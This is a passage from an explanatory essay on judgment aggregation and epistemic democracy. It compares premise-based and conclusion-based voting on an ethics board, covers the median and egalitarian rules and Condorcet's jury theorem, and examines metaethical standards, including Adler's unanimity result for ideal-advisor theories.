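When a premise is false, the comparison reverses. If both are false, a member votes wrongly on the conclusion only if she misjudges both, which has probability 0.09.

| Truth about the trial | Right verdict | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | Permissible | 61% | 49% |
| One true, one false | Not permissible | 83% | 89% |
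| Both false | Not permissible | 95% | 98% |

These figures are for a board of three. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the two procedures for different competence levels, group sizes and probabilities that each premise is true. Premise-based voting was usually more accurate, but conclusion-based voting did better when the group was small, its members were not very competent and the premises were seldom true. If each premise is as likely to be true as false, both procedures are right about 81% of the time overall with three members. With 13 members, premise-based voting is right 94% of the time and conclusion-based voting 86%.

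The advantage of conclusion-based voting comes from verdicts that are right for the wrong reasons. For example, if a trial is useless and dangerous, a member who thinks it is useless but safe still votes against it. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that if only verdicts reached for the right reasons count, premise-based voting is always better. Whenever a majority of members judge both premises correctly, a majority also judge each premise correctly. The reverse can fail, because the majorities on the two premises can consist of different people. By this standard, the board of three is right 61% of the time with premise-based voting and 49% with conclusion-based voting, whichever premises are true.

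An ethics board's reasons matter because researchers act on them. If the board rejects a trial only because its benefit is small, the researchers may redesign it to increase the benefit and leave an unacceptable risk unchanged. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, add that a decision made for bad reasons invites appeals even when it is right.

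Hartmann and Sprenger also object that Bovens and Rabinowicz's test is unfair, because it counts conclusion-based voting as wrong whenever no single combination of judgments has an absolute majority. But their own result favors premise-based voting even more strongly. If members are better than chance and err independently, premise-based voting is the best way to get every statement right among all procedures that aren't biased toward accepting or rejecting a premise. It is often only slightly better than choosing the most common combination of judgments.

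One weak point in the case for premise-based voting is the assumption that a member's two errors are independent. A member who is too enthusiastic about research may both overrate the benefit and underrate the risk. In the extreme case where both premises are true and every member gets either both right or both wrong, the two procedures always give the same verdict.

Premise-based voting also gives members a reason to misreport their views. The second member wants to stop the trial because of its risk. If she falsely votes that its benefit is small, the premise about benefit loses its majority and the board rejects the trial. She has no such reason to lie when the board votes only on the conclusion.

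The result can also depend on which statements serve as premises. Suppose the board counts a benefit as large if the treatment either prolongs life or relieves pain. One member thinks it only prolongs life, another that it only relieves pain, and the third that it does neither. Two of the three think the benefit is large, but if the board votes on the two effects separately, a majority rejects each. Bovens and Rabinowicz list this instability as an unsolved problem.

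The two kinds of wrong verdict are also not equally bad. When exactly one premise is false, premise-based voting by three members approves the trial 17% of the time, compared with 11% for conclusion-based voting. If a board thinks exposing patients to a bad trial is much worse than blocking a good one, it has a reason to vote on the conclusion, at least while it is small.

### The median rule

If the board doesn't want to decide in advance that premises take priority, it can use the median rule. This rule picks the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest disagreements with the members' ballots. Each time a member is overruled on a statement counts as one disagreement. Picking the set with the most agreements gives the same result (*Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, 2016). When the statements are comparisons between pairs of options, the median rule is the Kemeny rule.

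It gives a three-way tie for the board of three. A board of seven, adapted from an example by Hartmann and Sprenger, shows more clearly how it works.

| Members | Is the benefit large? | Is the risk acceptable? | Is the trial permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |

Approving the trial and accepting both premises produces eight disagreements, two for each of the four members who oppose the trial. Accepting only one premise produces ten, and rejecting everything produces 13. The median rule therefore leads to approval of the trial, as premise-based voting does.

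Suppose one of the three supporters decides that the risk is unacceptable and so opposes the trial. The majorities are then 5 to 2 that the benefit is large, 4 to 3 that the risk is acceptable, and 5 to 2 against the trial. Premise-based voting still approves the trial. But the median rule now accepts the benefit and rejects the risk and the trial, which gives eight disagreements, compared with ten for approval. In both cases the median rule overrules the smallest majority, as the Kemeny rule does in a three-option cycle.

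Whether it is best to overrule the smallest majority depends on what the votes are evidence of. If members judge the premises independently and infer the conclusion from them, their votes on the conclusion add no evidence, but the median rule counts them as if they did. Pivato shows that the median rule gives the maximum likelihood estimate when the statements are not logically linked and members err independently on each one with the same probability. In that case, the rule is the same as majority voting on each statement. When premises and conclusions are linked, the rule generally does not give a maximum likelihood estimate. It can still give the most probable answer under a simple noise model, but only if "central" sets of judgments, those with many other consistent sets close to them, have higher prior probability.

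For the ethics board, the most central set is the one that rejects everything, because it differs from two of the others on only one statement. Suppose each extra mistake makes a ballot 3/7 as probable, to match a competence of 0.7. Pivato's formula then implies that using the median rule amounts to assuming, before the vote, that the trial has a 14% chance of being permissible with a board of three, 6% with a board of seven and 1% with a board of 13. The size of the board is no evidence about the trial, so this assumption is a poor reason to use the rule. The rule's appeal as a compromise doesn't depend on any such assumption.

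### Sharing out the disagreement

Even as a compromise, the median rule may treat a minority harshly, because it depends only on the total number of disagreements. If six members accept all three statements and the seventh rejects them all, the rule accepts all three. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) propose an alternative for such cases and mention moral choices as an application. Their maximin property requires a rule to minimize the number of disagreements for the worst-off member.

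In this example, approving the trial overrules the seventh member on three statements, and rejecting everything overrules each of the other six on three. If the board accepts one premise but rejects the other and the trial, it overrules each of the six on two statements and the seventh on one. A maximin rule therefore blocks the trial, although six of the seven members support it, and would still block it with 600 supporters. The rule is hard to defend on the epistemic view because it ignores nearly all the evidence in the votes. A proceduralist might accept it on a board where the same person keeps losing, but it comes close to giving her a veto.

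Botan and colleagues also consider an equity property, which requires the gap between the most and least overruled members to be as small as possible. This can produce odd results. Suppose a board has two members who both think the risk is acceptable but disagree about whether the benefit is large, and therefore about whether to approve the trial. To overrule them equally, the board must conclude that the benefit is large but the risk is unacceptable, and so reject the trial, even though both members think the risk is acceptable.

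Botan and colleagues prove that no rule with either property can always prevent members from gaining by exaggerating. Suppose the seventh member thinks the benefit is large and objects only to the risk. If she votes honestly, a maximin rule gives a three-way tie, and one of the tied outcomes approves the trial. If she falsely denies that the benefit is large, the outcome that approves the trial drops out and the board is certain to block it.

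## Is there a moral truth that votes could track?

Calculating how often an ethics board is right about a trial makes sense only if there is something to be right about. A trial can establish whether a treatment shrinks tumors, but it is less clear what would make a risk acceptable.

The epistemic view needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on how the vote turns out. Otherwise the winning answer is correct by definition, and no voting rule can be better than another at finding it. The view also needs voters who do better than chance by that standard. These requirements are in tension, because the more the standard differs from what people already think, the less reason there is to expect them to do better than chance.

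### The general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a standard that votes could track in *The Social Contract* (1762), 23 years before Condorcet's essay. According to his chapter *Voting*, an assembly that votes on a law is asking citizens whether the law conforms to the general will, which aims at the common interest, rather than whether they like it. Each vote is an opinion on that question, and counting the votes gives the answer. Rousseau concludes that a citizen on the losing side was mistaken about the general will.

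In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, another chapter of the book, Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the will of all, which is only the sum of what people want for themselves. He admits that the people are often deceived about their own good, but he expects well-informed citizens to decide well as long as they do not form factions.

In *Rousseau's General Will*, Grofman and Feld (1988) found three of Condorcet's assumptions in Rousseau's theory: that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it when citizens sincerely try to identify it. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) objects that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will, in which case the jury theorem does not apply. But Rousseau says a majority can be deceived about the common good, so its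 opinion cannot always define that good. He equates the majority's opinion with the general will only while the majority still has "all the qualities of the general will", and he gives no simple test for that.

*Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), an exchange about Grofman and Feld's article, raised other doubts. Jeremy Waldron argued that Rousseau had little faith in voters' competence. Rousseau asked how a "blind multitude" could write good laws, and his solution was a wise lawgiver. David Estlund added that factions do more than reduce the number of independent opinions. Someone voting for her faction's good is answering a different question from someone voting for everyone's good, so their votes cannot be pooled as evidence about either question.

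The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the epistemic view its modern form in 1986. As Schwartzberg (2015) recounts in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, Cohen held that reasonable followers of Rousseau treat majority judgments as an imperfect way to identify the general will. His account has three elements: an independent standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice or the common good; votes that express beliefs about what meets that standard; and people who adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. It leaves open what makes a decision meet the standard.

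### Three candidates for the standard

Goodin and Spiekermann (2018), in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*, are mainly concerned with ordinary facts, but they suggest that any of three views about morality would allow the jury theorem to apply to politics:

- Moral realism: there are facts about what is morally valuable, and they make moral judgments true or false.
- Moral conventionalism: moral norms are social constructs, and the correct decision is the one that the community's own norms recommend.
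- Moral majoritarianism: people have different values, so different answers are correct from their different points of view. The community should adopt the answer that is correct from the point of view of its larger part.

On the usual realist view, allocating the drug by lottery could be wrong even if everyone in the world approved of it. For a conventionalist, whether the lottery is wrong depends on the norms of the community the hospital serves, and for a majoritarian, it depends on which scheme best fits the values most people in that community hold.

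Even under majoritarianism, a majority can be wrong, because people can misjudge what their own values recommend. Suppose 60% of voters have values that favor *a* over *b*, the other 40% have values that favor *b*, and each voter has a 70% chance of working out which option her values favor. In a large electorate, *a* gets about 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the vote. If a share *s* of the voters have values that favor *a*, and each voter judges her own values correctly with probability *p*, the expected share is *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*). This is above one half whenever *s* and *p* both are. So if voters err independently, a large electorate will almost always choose the option that fits the majority's values, though a small one may not. Nicholas Miller made a similar argument in 1986, with interests in place of values.

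The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* points out that votes could also track moral facts constructed by a society, as long as the society constructs them before the vote. Some philosophers construct moral facts from the preferences of idealized judges. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, requires only a minimal sense of moral truth: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Most people accept moral truth in this sense, but that does not show that voters are any good at finding it.

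### Could voters do worse than chance?

Goodin and Spiekermann consider the competence requirement modest. Someone who knows nothing about a question will do as well as a coin flip, so it seems that even a little relevant information should make her more likely to be right than wrong.

Condorcet was less confident. In passages that Estlund and colleagues quote, he reasoned that only prejudice could make a voter do worse than chance. He thought very large assemblies were bound to include many ignorant and prejudiced people, and so would be wrong on many questions. He advised letting such assemblies decide only matters like security and property, where people's own interests would be enough to guide them.

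Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that a person can easily be "dumber than a coin flip", because people's opinions form systems and a bad system produces one error after another. Coin flips would answer about half of all yes-or-no questions about women's rights correctly, but a thoroughly sexist voter may get nearly all of them wrong. Estlund also considers two opposing parties in Congress. On the questions that divide them, one party's success rate is 1 minus the other's, so they cannot both be better than chance. If either party could be the one that is usually wrong, it is not absurd to think that the average member might be too.

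Assemblies upheld slavery for centuries, and if it was as wrong then as it is now, they were reliably mistaken. They also excluded the people they enslaved, which gives some support to Goodin and Spiekermann's hope that a wide franchise will reduce prejudice by making voters more diverse. But a wide franchise won't help much if most voters share the prejudice, or if its victims are foreigners who cannot vote.

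### What a 60 to 40 vote implies

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest working backward from the result to the voters' competence. Suppose a large electorate votes 60 to 40 for *a* over *b*, and the voters are independent and equally competent. With so many voters, the vote shares are close to each voter's probabilities of choosing *a* and *b*, so competence must be about 0.6 if *a* is correct and about 0.4 if *b* is correct.

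As with rankings, we cannot tell from the votes alone which of these is true, so we have to rely on what we believed before the vote. Suppose someone had no view about *a* and *b*, but thought voters' competence on such a question was three times as likely to be 0.6 as 0.4. By Bayes' rule, she should be 75% confident that the majority is right, whether 1,000 people voted or 10 million.

Goodin and Estlund think the choice between two figures is still useful because it is sometimes easy. People inclined to trust their fellow citizens will find it hard to believe that those citizens are right only 30% of the time, so a 70 to 30 vote will persuade them. A very close vote won't persuade them, because they can much more easily believe that competence is 49.9% instead of 50.1%. This removes an odd feature of the jury theorem, which makes a narrow majority in a huge electorate almost as trustworthy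 as a landslide.

But trusting the majority is not always reasonable. Goodin and Estlund imagine a 90 to 10 vote on a racially charged issue in an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black. Such a vote probably reflects race more than truth. In 1964, about 98% of the senators who voted on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution supported giving President Johnson authority to use force in Vietnam. If they had judged independently, this would suggest that senators are right about 98% of the time on such questions, or only about 2% of the time, and both are hard to believe. Goodin and Estlund conclude that the senators did not judge independently, but all relied on Johnson's fabrications.

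### Why don't competent legislatures agree?

One vote cannot show whether voters are better than chance, but comparing many votes might. Schamberger, in *The Metaethical Dilemma of Epistemic Democracy*, takes this approach and concludes that none of Goodin and Spiekermann's three standards will work. If realism is true, it is doubtful that voters are competent. If conventionalism or majoritarianism is true, we cannot expect voters to be both competent and sincere. The argument about realism has five steps:

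1. Moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so they do not keep changing or differ from country to country.
2. If the jury theorem's conditions hold, large legislatures almost always choose the correct option.
3. Legislatures that face the same moral question should therefore almost always agree, and they should seldom change their minds.
4. In fact, some parliaments have legalized same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and majority opinion on most issues keeps changing.
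5. So at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold.

If ten legislatures were each right 99% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions. Real legislatures don't seem to come close to this on the questions Schamberger lists.

This is a good argument against the claim that democracies are nearly infallible, but it is much weaker against more modest claims. When two legislatures give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of questions, their average error rate must be at least 15%, but it need not be higher. Schamberger thinks the argument also rules out using the theorem to show that democracies are right more often than other regimes. But democracies could be wrong fairly often and still do better than dictatorships, and Schamberger grants that democracies agree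 with one another more than other regimes do.

Democracies also agree about some very important things, such as abolishing slavery and protecting freedom of religion and speech. Schamberger accepts that there are good reasons to think these decisions correct. He replies that courts and parliaments still argue about how far such freedoms extend, and that most votes concern matters like welfare spending, where policy changes back and forth with the government. But parliaments rarely vote on settled questions, so current votes make democracies look more divided on moral questions than they are. His reply still applies to open questions, which are the ones people need a vote to answer.

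Agreement also does not show that a decision is correct. Schamberger notes that many Western countries restricted immigration and asylum during the same decade, and he presumes that most political philosophers would call this moral decline.

Some disagreements may be about facts. Two parliaments can agree about how bad addiction and imprisonment are but expect different results from legalizing a drug. As the ethics board example showed, people can be competent on each premise and still do worse than chance on the conclusion. Differences between laws are therefore weak evidence that voters are bad at judging values. But this does not show that the jury theorem applies to votes on laws, since a law is correct only if it is right given both the values and the facts.

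Laws may also differ because countries' circumstances differ. More public spending could be right for a rich country in a slump and wrong for one with heavy debts. A utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences and interests as far as possible, might support more funding for churches in a country where more people are religious. Schamberger accepts such cases but doubts that they explain opposite laws on abortion, euthanasia or same-sex marriage. He argues that the people directly affected by these laws have so much at stake that their interests usually outweigh everyone else's. He observes that utilitarians who write about these issues seldom recommend opposite laws for different countries.

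A variant of this objection is that public acceptance is itself a moral reason for a law, and that acceptance varies. Schamberger replies that acceptance can justify only small differences, because popularity does not make an unjust law correct.

He also imagines that members of the British Parliament and the US Congress trade seats after living in each other's countries long enough to know them well. He expects the British members to spend more on health care and shorten most prison sentences, and the Americans to push British policy the other way. Nobody has run this experiment, but the result he expects is easy to believe. It would mean that the countries' laws differ partly because of who votes on them, not only because of local conditions.

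### Upbringing as a common cause

The British members in this example would presumably bring the moral views they grew up with. Their shared upbringing is a common cause of their votes, as a misleading report would be if they had all read it.

Suppose a country's upbringing favors the right answer on 70% of yes-or-no moral questions, and each voter independently follows that upbringing 80% of the time. Each voter is then right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, which is above chance. But the majority of a huge electorate almost always follows the upbringing, so it is right only about 70% of the time. The majorities in two such countries would disagree on about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions if their upbringings erred independently of each other.

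So legislatures may still disagree often even if realism is true and voters are better than chance on average. In this example, independence fails. Schamberger allows for this, since he concludes only that voters are incompetent or that some other condition fails, but the remedy depends on which condition it is. Adding more people like the current members makes a committee's decisions worse if those members are worse than chance. If they instead share the errors of one upbringing, it may help to add members who grew up elsewhere.

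Nobody knows how often an upbringing favors the right answer. We can't learn this from the size of the majority, just as we can't use it to detect misleading evidence. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either, because upbringings in different countries can share errors, as the long acceptance of slavery shows.

### Judging votes by a community's own values

Disagreement between countries is no problem for conventionalism or majoritarianism, because the correct answer can differ from country to country. Politicians also seem to have an easier task on these views, since they can learn from opinion polls what most people value and want. Schamberger objects that many politicians are not trying to find this out. Some follow the polls, but others follow their conscience, their party or their idea of the national interest.

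The philosopher Jonathan Wolff called this the mixed-motivation problem in 1994. It can make the result of a vote misleading. In an invented vote on a new tax, for example, half of the 1,000 voters support the tax if it benefits them, and the other half support it if they think it serves the common good.

| Voters | Would benefit | Think it serves the common good | Vote for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
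| 500 who vote for their own interests | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 500 who vote for the common good | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| All 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

The tax wins 60% of the vote, although only 40% of voters would benefit from it and only 40% think it serves the common good.

Mixed motives don't always make votes unreliable, however. When there are two options, even a random vote will favor the one the community's values recommend half the time, whereas Schamberger thinks that representatives who vote for other reasons will rarely choose it. A politician's conscience is also probably shaped in part by the community she grew up in. Suppose a fifth of a parliament tries to follow the community's values and succeeds 80% of the time, while the others choose the recommended option half the time. Average competence is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, which is enough for the jury theorem if the votes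 are independent. The objection works only if other motives tend to turn votes against the community's values, or if members vote in blocs, as they often do when they follow a party line.

Schamberger's other objection seems more serious. If a community's values determine what is correct, then banning same-sex marriage is correct wherever those values oppose such marriages. A critic could still say that parliament had misread the community's values, but not that the values themselves were unjust, which is what abolitionists in slaveholding societies often had to say. Conventionalism and majoritarianism make it easier for voters to be right, but only by ruling out the kind of mistake that moral reformers most want to correct.

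### Voting without a moral truth

A proceduralist doesn't need to settle any of this, because a majority vote between two drug schemes gives each committee member an equal say whether or not either scheme is correct.

Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair. Nobody can change the outcome, so everyone has an equal chance of doing so, and a toss costs far less than an election. Yet hardly anyone would let a coin choose a country's laws. Estlund infers that we want votes partly because we expect people's opinions to be at least somewhat better than random.

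Estlund's objection shows that equal treatment alone is not enough, but a proceduralist can still prefer voting to a coin toss. A coin can pick an option that everybody opposes, and a proceduralist may want a rule that responds to people's opinions simply because they have to live with the result. May's conditions for majority rule include responsiveness as well as equal treatment, and a coin toss is not responsive.

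Estlund defends a mixture of the two views that he calls epistemic proceduralism. A democratic decision has authority because of the procedure that produced it, and the procedure confers authority partly because it tends to do better than chance. He compares this to a jury trial. A jailer who thinks a prisoner is innocent may not let him go, even if the jury was mistaken. But a verdict reached by lot would not bind the jailer in the same way.

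Estlund relies on discussion for this, because it lets people combine what each of them knows. He does not rely on the jury theorem, because he doubts that individual voters are better than chance. His claim is more modest than near-infallibility, but it still requires the group to do better than chance on moral questions, and discussion may not achieve this if everyone shares the same prejudice.

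In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that when there is no independent authority on which decision is correct, there is at least a provisional epistemic case for deciding democratically. This would justify a vote on the drug schemes without anyone having to show that the committee is usually right.

These views also differ on what a committee member should think when she loses a vote. Rousseau holds that she has learned she was mistaken. Estlund holds that she can still believe the majority chose the wrong scheme, but that she should help carry it out unless it is too unjust.

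## Can moral facts be built from the preferences of ideal judges?

A committee member who believes that the majority chose the wrong drug scheme needs to explain what would make her right. According to ideal-advisor theories, moral facts are facts about what people would prefer if they were well informed, rational and impartial. If the lottery is wrong, it is wrong because people would oppose it under those conditions.

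Unlike the actual committee, ideal advisors who all agree cannot then be mistaken, because their agreement is what makes something right. If they disagree, the theory needs a rule for turning their preferences into moral facts. This rule would create the answer, whereas Condorcet wanted a rule that estimates an answer that already exists. Adler noticed that philosophers had hardly discussed how such a rule might work, and used social choice theory to find out.

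### Who the ideal judges are

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an action is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's ideal observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. (A more modest theory, which Ben-Moshe defends in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, builds on the impartial spectator of the 18th-century philosopher Adam Smith.)

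Peter Railton replaced the observer with people in general. On his account, an action is wrong if we would all disapprove of allowing it in our basic scheme of cooperation, supposing we had full information and considered everyone's well-being impartially. For Michael Smith, there is a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. Richard Brandt suggested that an action is wrong if it breaks any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for their society. If they supported different codes, Brandt's fallback was to let "wrong" refer to the code that the individual speaker would support if she were rational. The drawback is that two people who disagree about the lottery could then both be right.

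According to Adler, such theories are attractive because they allow moral statements to be true without any mysterious moral properties, since facts about what people would prefer are psychological facts. The theories also explain how people can be wrong about morality and still be motivated by it. Someone with poor information may misjudge what a better-informed person would want. But if she believes that a calmer and better-informed version of herself would want her to keep a promise, that belief tends to motivate her to keep it.

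Critics object that "impartial" and "rational" are value-laden words, so the theory explains moral facts by other facts of the same kind. Adler answers that these words may also refer to psychological states, which we could identify by investigation, as chemists found that water is H2O. This answer works only if we can recognize impartiality without first settling moral questions. People who disagree about whether a doctor may give her own patients priority may also disagree about whether a doctor who does so is impartial.

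### Must ideal judges agree?

If all ideal advisors necessarily had the same complete ranking, that ranking would be the moral ranking, and nobody would need a voting rule. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that rational people converge. He held that a desire is rationally justified only if other people could also see the justification. If two people have the same information and reason equally well but still want different things, neither can justify her desire to the other.

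Adler replies that this depends on what counts as a justification. Suppose one person prefers Renaissance painting because it fits her deepest aesthetic values, and another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can understand the other's justification without sharing the preference. Smith needs to exclude justifications that refer to the person's own values, but the concept of rationality doesn't clearly exclude them. On a view that goes back to David Hume, rational preferences only have to be coherent.

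Requiring impartiality doesn't guarantee that advisors will agree. An advisor might disregard her own place in society and still favor much higher income taxes because she has always valued equality most. Another advisor, equally impartial, might care more about total well-being. Adler concludes that one can reasonably accept or reject the claim that ideal advisors would converge.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, had already challenged Smith's claim that there would be no reasons without convergence. Smith thought that rational desires are too arbitrary to give us reasons if they depend on what we happened to want at the start. Sobel answers that a preference for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary in this sense but still gives someone a reason to choose chocolate. This is convincing for ice cream, but the drug committee needs reasons that hold for people who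 don't share its members' desires, and Sobel grants that his alternative probably can't supply those.

Smith has since changed his mind about the argument, though he still thinks morality is objective. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his earlier route "a dead end" and tries instead to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

Smith also suggested that if rational people do not converge, there are no moral facts. Adler sees no reason to accept this. People often disagree about morality and still assert moral truths, and a suitable rule could produce some moral facts even from advisors who disagree.

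### What the rule has to satisfy

Adler lets each advisor's ranking be incomplete. It must be transitive, so an advisor who ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* also ranks *a* above *c*. But she may find two options noncomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If two options are equally good, slightly improving one makes it better than the other, whereas noncomparable options may remain noncomparable after such an improvement. The moral ranking that results from the advisors' preferences can also be incomplete. Adler therefore avoids Arrow's theorem, which requires a complete collective ranking.

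For any two options *x* and *y*, Adler's rule must meet these conditions:

- Weak Pareto: if every advisor strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is morally better.
- Intermediate Pareto: if every advisor thinks *x* is at least as good as *y*, then it is morally at least as good.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which advisor holds which ranking.
- Independence: how *x* and *y* compare morally depends only on how the advisors compare those two.
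- Across-Situation Ranking Consistency: if the advisors' rankings of one set of options have the same pattern as their rankings of another set, the two moral rankings also have the same pattern.

If the advisors' preferences were only evidence of moral facts, weak Pareto would be doubtful because a unanimous group could be wrong. Anonymity would also be doubtful, because some advisors might be more expert than others and deserve more weight. The consistency condition likewise reflects the idea that preferences make the facts. If the same pattern of preferences produced one moral ranking for drug schemes and a different one for tax policies, something besides those preferences would be helping to determine what is right.

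The result also depends on which disagreements are possible among ideal advisors. Adler compares three options that differ only in whether 0, 10 or 100,000 babies are tortured. It is hard to believe that any ideal advisor could prefer more torture. But if one policy causes physical injuries, another a substantial loss of liberty and a third pain, any ranking seems possible. Adler calls a set of options "Universal Domain" if every combination of advisors' rankings of those options is possible.

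### Why only unanimity survives

Adler proves that if there are more than two options and every combination of rankings is possible, only one rule meets Anonymity, Independence and the two Pareto conditions. This is the Unanimity Rule, under which *x* is morally at least as good as *y* if and only if every advisor thinks it is. The two options are therefore noncomparable if one advisor strictly prefers *x* and another strictly prefers *y*, or if even one advisor finds them noncomparable.

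Requiring a very large majority does not guarantee that "better than" is transitive. Suppose there are 13 advisors and the rule makes one option better than another whenever at least 12 of them prefer it. Eleven advisors rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, one ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and one ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Then 12 prefer *x* to *y* and 12 prefer *y* to *z*, so *x* must be better than *z*. But only 11 prefer *x* to *z*, one too few. Lower thresholds can fail in the same way, and only a threshold of 13 never does.

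The general proof builds on Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, which allowed gaps in the collective ranking but not in the individual ones. Call a group decisive if an option is morally better whenever the whole group strictly prefers it. By weak Pareto, all the advisors together are decisive, so there must be a smallest decisive group. Weymark shows that each member of this group has a veto, in the following steps:

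1. Suppose some members of the group prefer *x* to *y* and the others do not. Add a third option, *w*, which the whole group ranks below *x*. The members who prefer *x* to *y* also rank *w* above *y*, as does everyone outside the group. The remaining members rank *y* above *w*.
2. The group is decisive, so *x* is better than *w*. If *y* were at least as good as *x*, then *y* would also be better than *w*.
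3. In that case, the only advisors who prefer *y* to *w* would have prevailed against everybody else. By a standard lemma, a group that can do this for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. But these advisors are only part of the smallest decisive group, which is a contradiction.
4. So *y* is not at least as good as *x*. By Independence, this holds wherever the advisors place *w*.

Any member of the group can therefore stop *y* from being at least as good as *x* by preferring *x*, and by anonymity so can every other advisor. Adler also proves that an advisor can do this by finding the two options noncomparable. The rest of the rule follows from intermediate Pareto, which makes *x* at least as good as *y* when no advisor prefers *y* or finds the two noncomparable.

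Some readers may doubt intermediate Pareto because it leads to the conclusion that *x* is morally better when one advisor strictly prefers *x* and the other 12 are indifferent. In a footnote, Adler reports that other rules remain possible if the condition covers only the case where every advisor is indifferent. One such rule makes *x* better only if every advisor strictly prefers it. But under all these rules, the options are still noncomparable if two advisors have opposite strict preferences.

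### The committee as ideal advisors

Suppose the drug committee's 13 rankings came from ideal advisors. Even the largest majority, for *b* over *c*, has two dissenters, so no scheme is morally better than another, and no two are equally good. If the two advisors who put the lottery first switched to the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, then *b* would be better than *c*, but *a* would still be noncomparable with both.

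The rule does settle some questions. If the hospital could also throw the drug away, and every advisor ranked that last, all three schemes would be better than wasting it. The theory therefore helps with plain wrongs, but it helps least with the contested questions that lead people to vote.

This is a problem for anyone who wants ideal advisors to provide the independent standard that the epistemic view of voting needs. An actual committee's votes could be evidence of what ideal advisors would prefer. But if ideal advisors would disagree about *a* and *b*, neither scheme is morally better, so a vote between them has no correct winner.

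Adding advisors makes this worse. Suppose each ideal advisor has a 99% chance of preferring *x* to *y*, independently of the others. Thirteen advisors will all prefer *x* about 88% of the time, but 1,000 will do so only about once in 23,000 cases. The Unanimity Rule therefore yields fewer moral facts as advisors are added, whereas in Condorcet's theorem adding voters makes a majority more reliable. Firth, Railton and Smith include everyone among the advisors.

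A theorist also cannot simply insist that there is always a best option. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a study of how to combine networks of relations, reports a theorem by Pini and colleagues about incomplete rankings that must have a top or a bottom. With three or more options, any rule for combining such rankings that meets Arrow's other conditions is a dictatorship.

### Three ways out, and what they cost

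One way to avoid the Unanimity Rule is to limit how ideal advisors can disagree. If an odd number of advisors each have a complete ranking and their preferences meet Duncan Black's condition, as they might for tax rates, majority voting always gives a coherent moral ranking. But the consistency condition removes most of this advantage, because it requires the same pattern of preferences to produce the same result on every subject. Any pattern possible for three tax rates is also possible for injury, loss of liberty and pain. Only the Unanimity Rule works for those three harms, so it must apply to the tax rates too. To keep majority voting, a theorist must deny that ideal advisors could disagree freely about any set of options like the three harms, or accept that it takes more advisors to make something right on some subjects than on others.

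A more drastic limit is to consider only the preferences that ideal advisors would actually have. Independence compares different possible sets of preferences, so with only one set it would rule nothing out. Adler objects that a law of nature also covers cases that never happen. For example, it implies that salt would dissolve if someone put it in water, even if no one does. A law that connects preferences to moral facts should likewise determine what would be right if the advisors had other preferences. This is a reasonable demand on a theory that claims to explain moral facts, but it gives disagreements that may never occur a large influence over the rule.

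A theorist can instead drop Independence and use a rule such as the Borda count, which would make *b* morally best for the drug committee. Adler thinks there is a plausible argument for this, because the Unanimity Rule leaves so many options noncomparable. His objection appeals to the ordinary idea that how two options compare depends only on what those two are like. If a government is choosing between a policy that makes people happier and one that leaves them freer, it would be odd for the better choice to depend on whether the government is also considering a health policy.

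The Borda count can have this effect. While the lottery is available, *b* beats *a* by 16 points to 14. If the hospital then finds that it cannot run a lottery, *a* beats *b* by 8 to 5. Adler's example doesn't quite fit the formal condition, though, because it adds an option, whereas Independence is about two sets of preferences over the same options. A theorist could avoid the problem by running a single Borda count over every scheme anyone might consider. But whether *a* is better than *b* would then depend on how the advisors rank schemes that no hospital will adopt, which is almost as odd.

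Dropping Independence also leaves the theorist to choose among many rules. The Kemeny rule makes *a* best and the Borda count makes *b* best. On the epistemic view, the theorist could use a noise model to choose between them, but here there is no error to model, because the advisors' preferences determine the correct answer. Rules are otherwise usually chosen for their fairness, but it is unclear why hypothetical advisors would have any claim to a fair say.

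The remaining solution is to use the strength of the advisors' preferences, which means dropping both Independence and the consistency condition. Each advisor would give every option a number, and a rule would combine the numbers, much as economists combine measures of well-being. Adler doubts that these numbers would measure anything. It makes sense to tell Ron to spend his money on headache therapy instead of a large television because the therapy will make a bigger difference to his life. But it would be strange to tell him to give to a hunger charity because this will make a bigger difference to his moral satisfaction.

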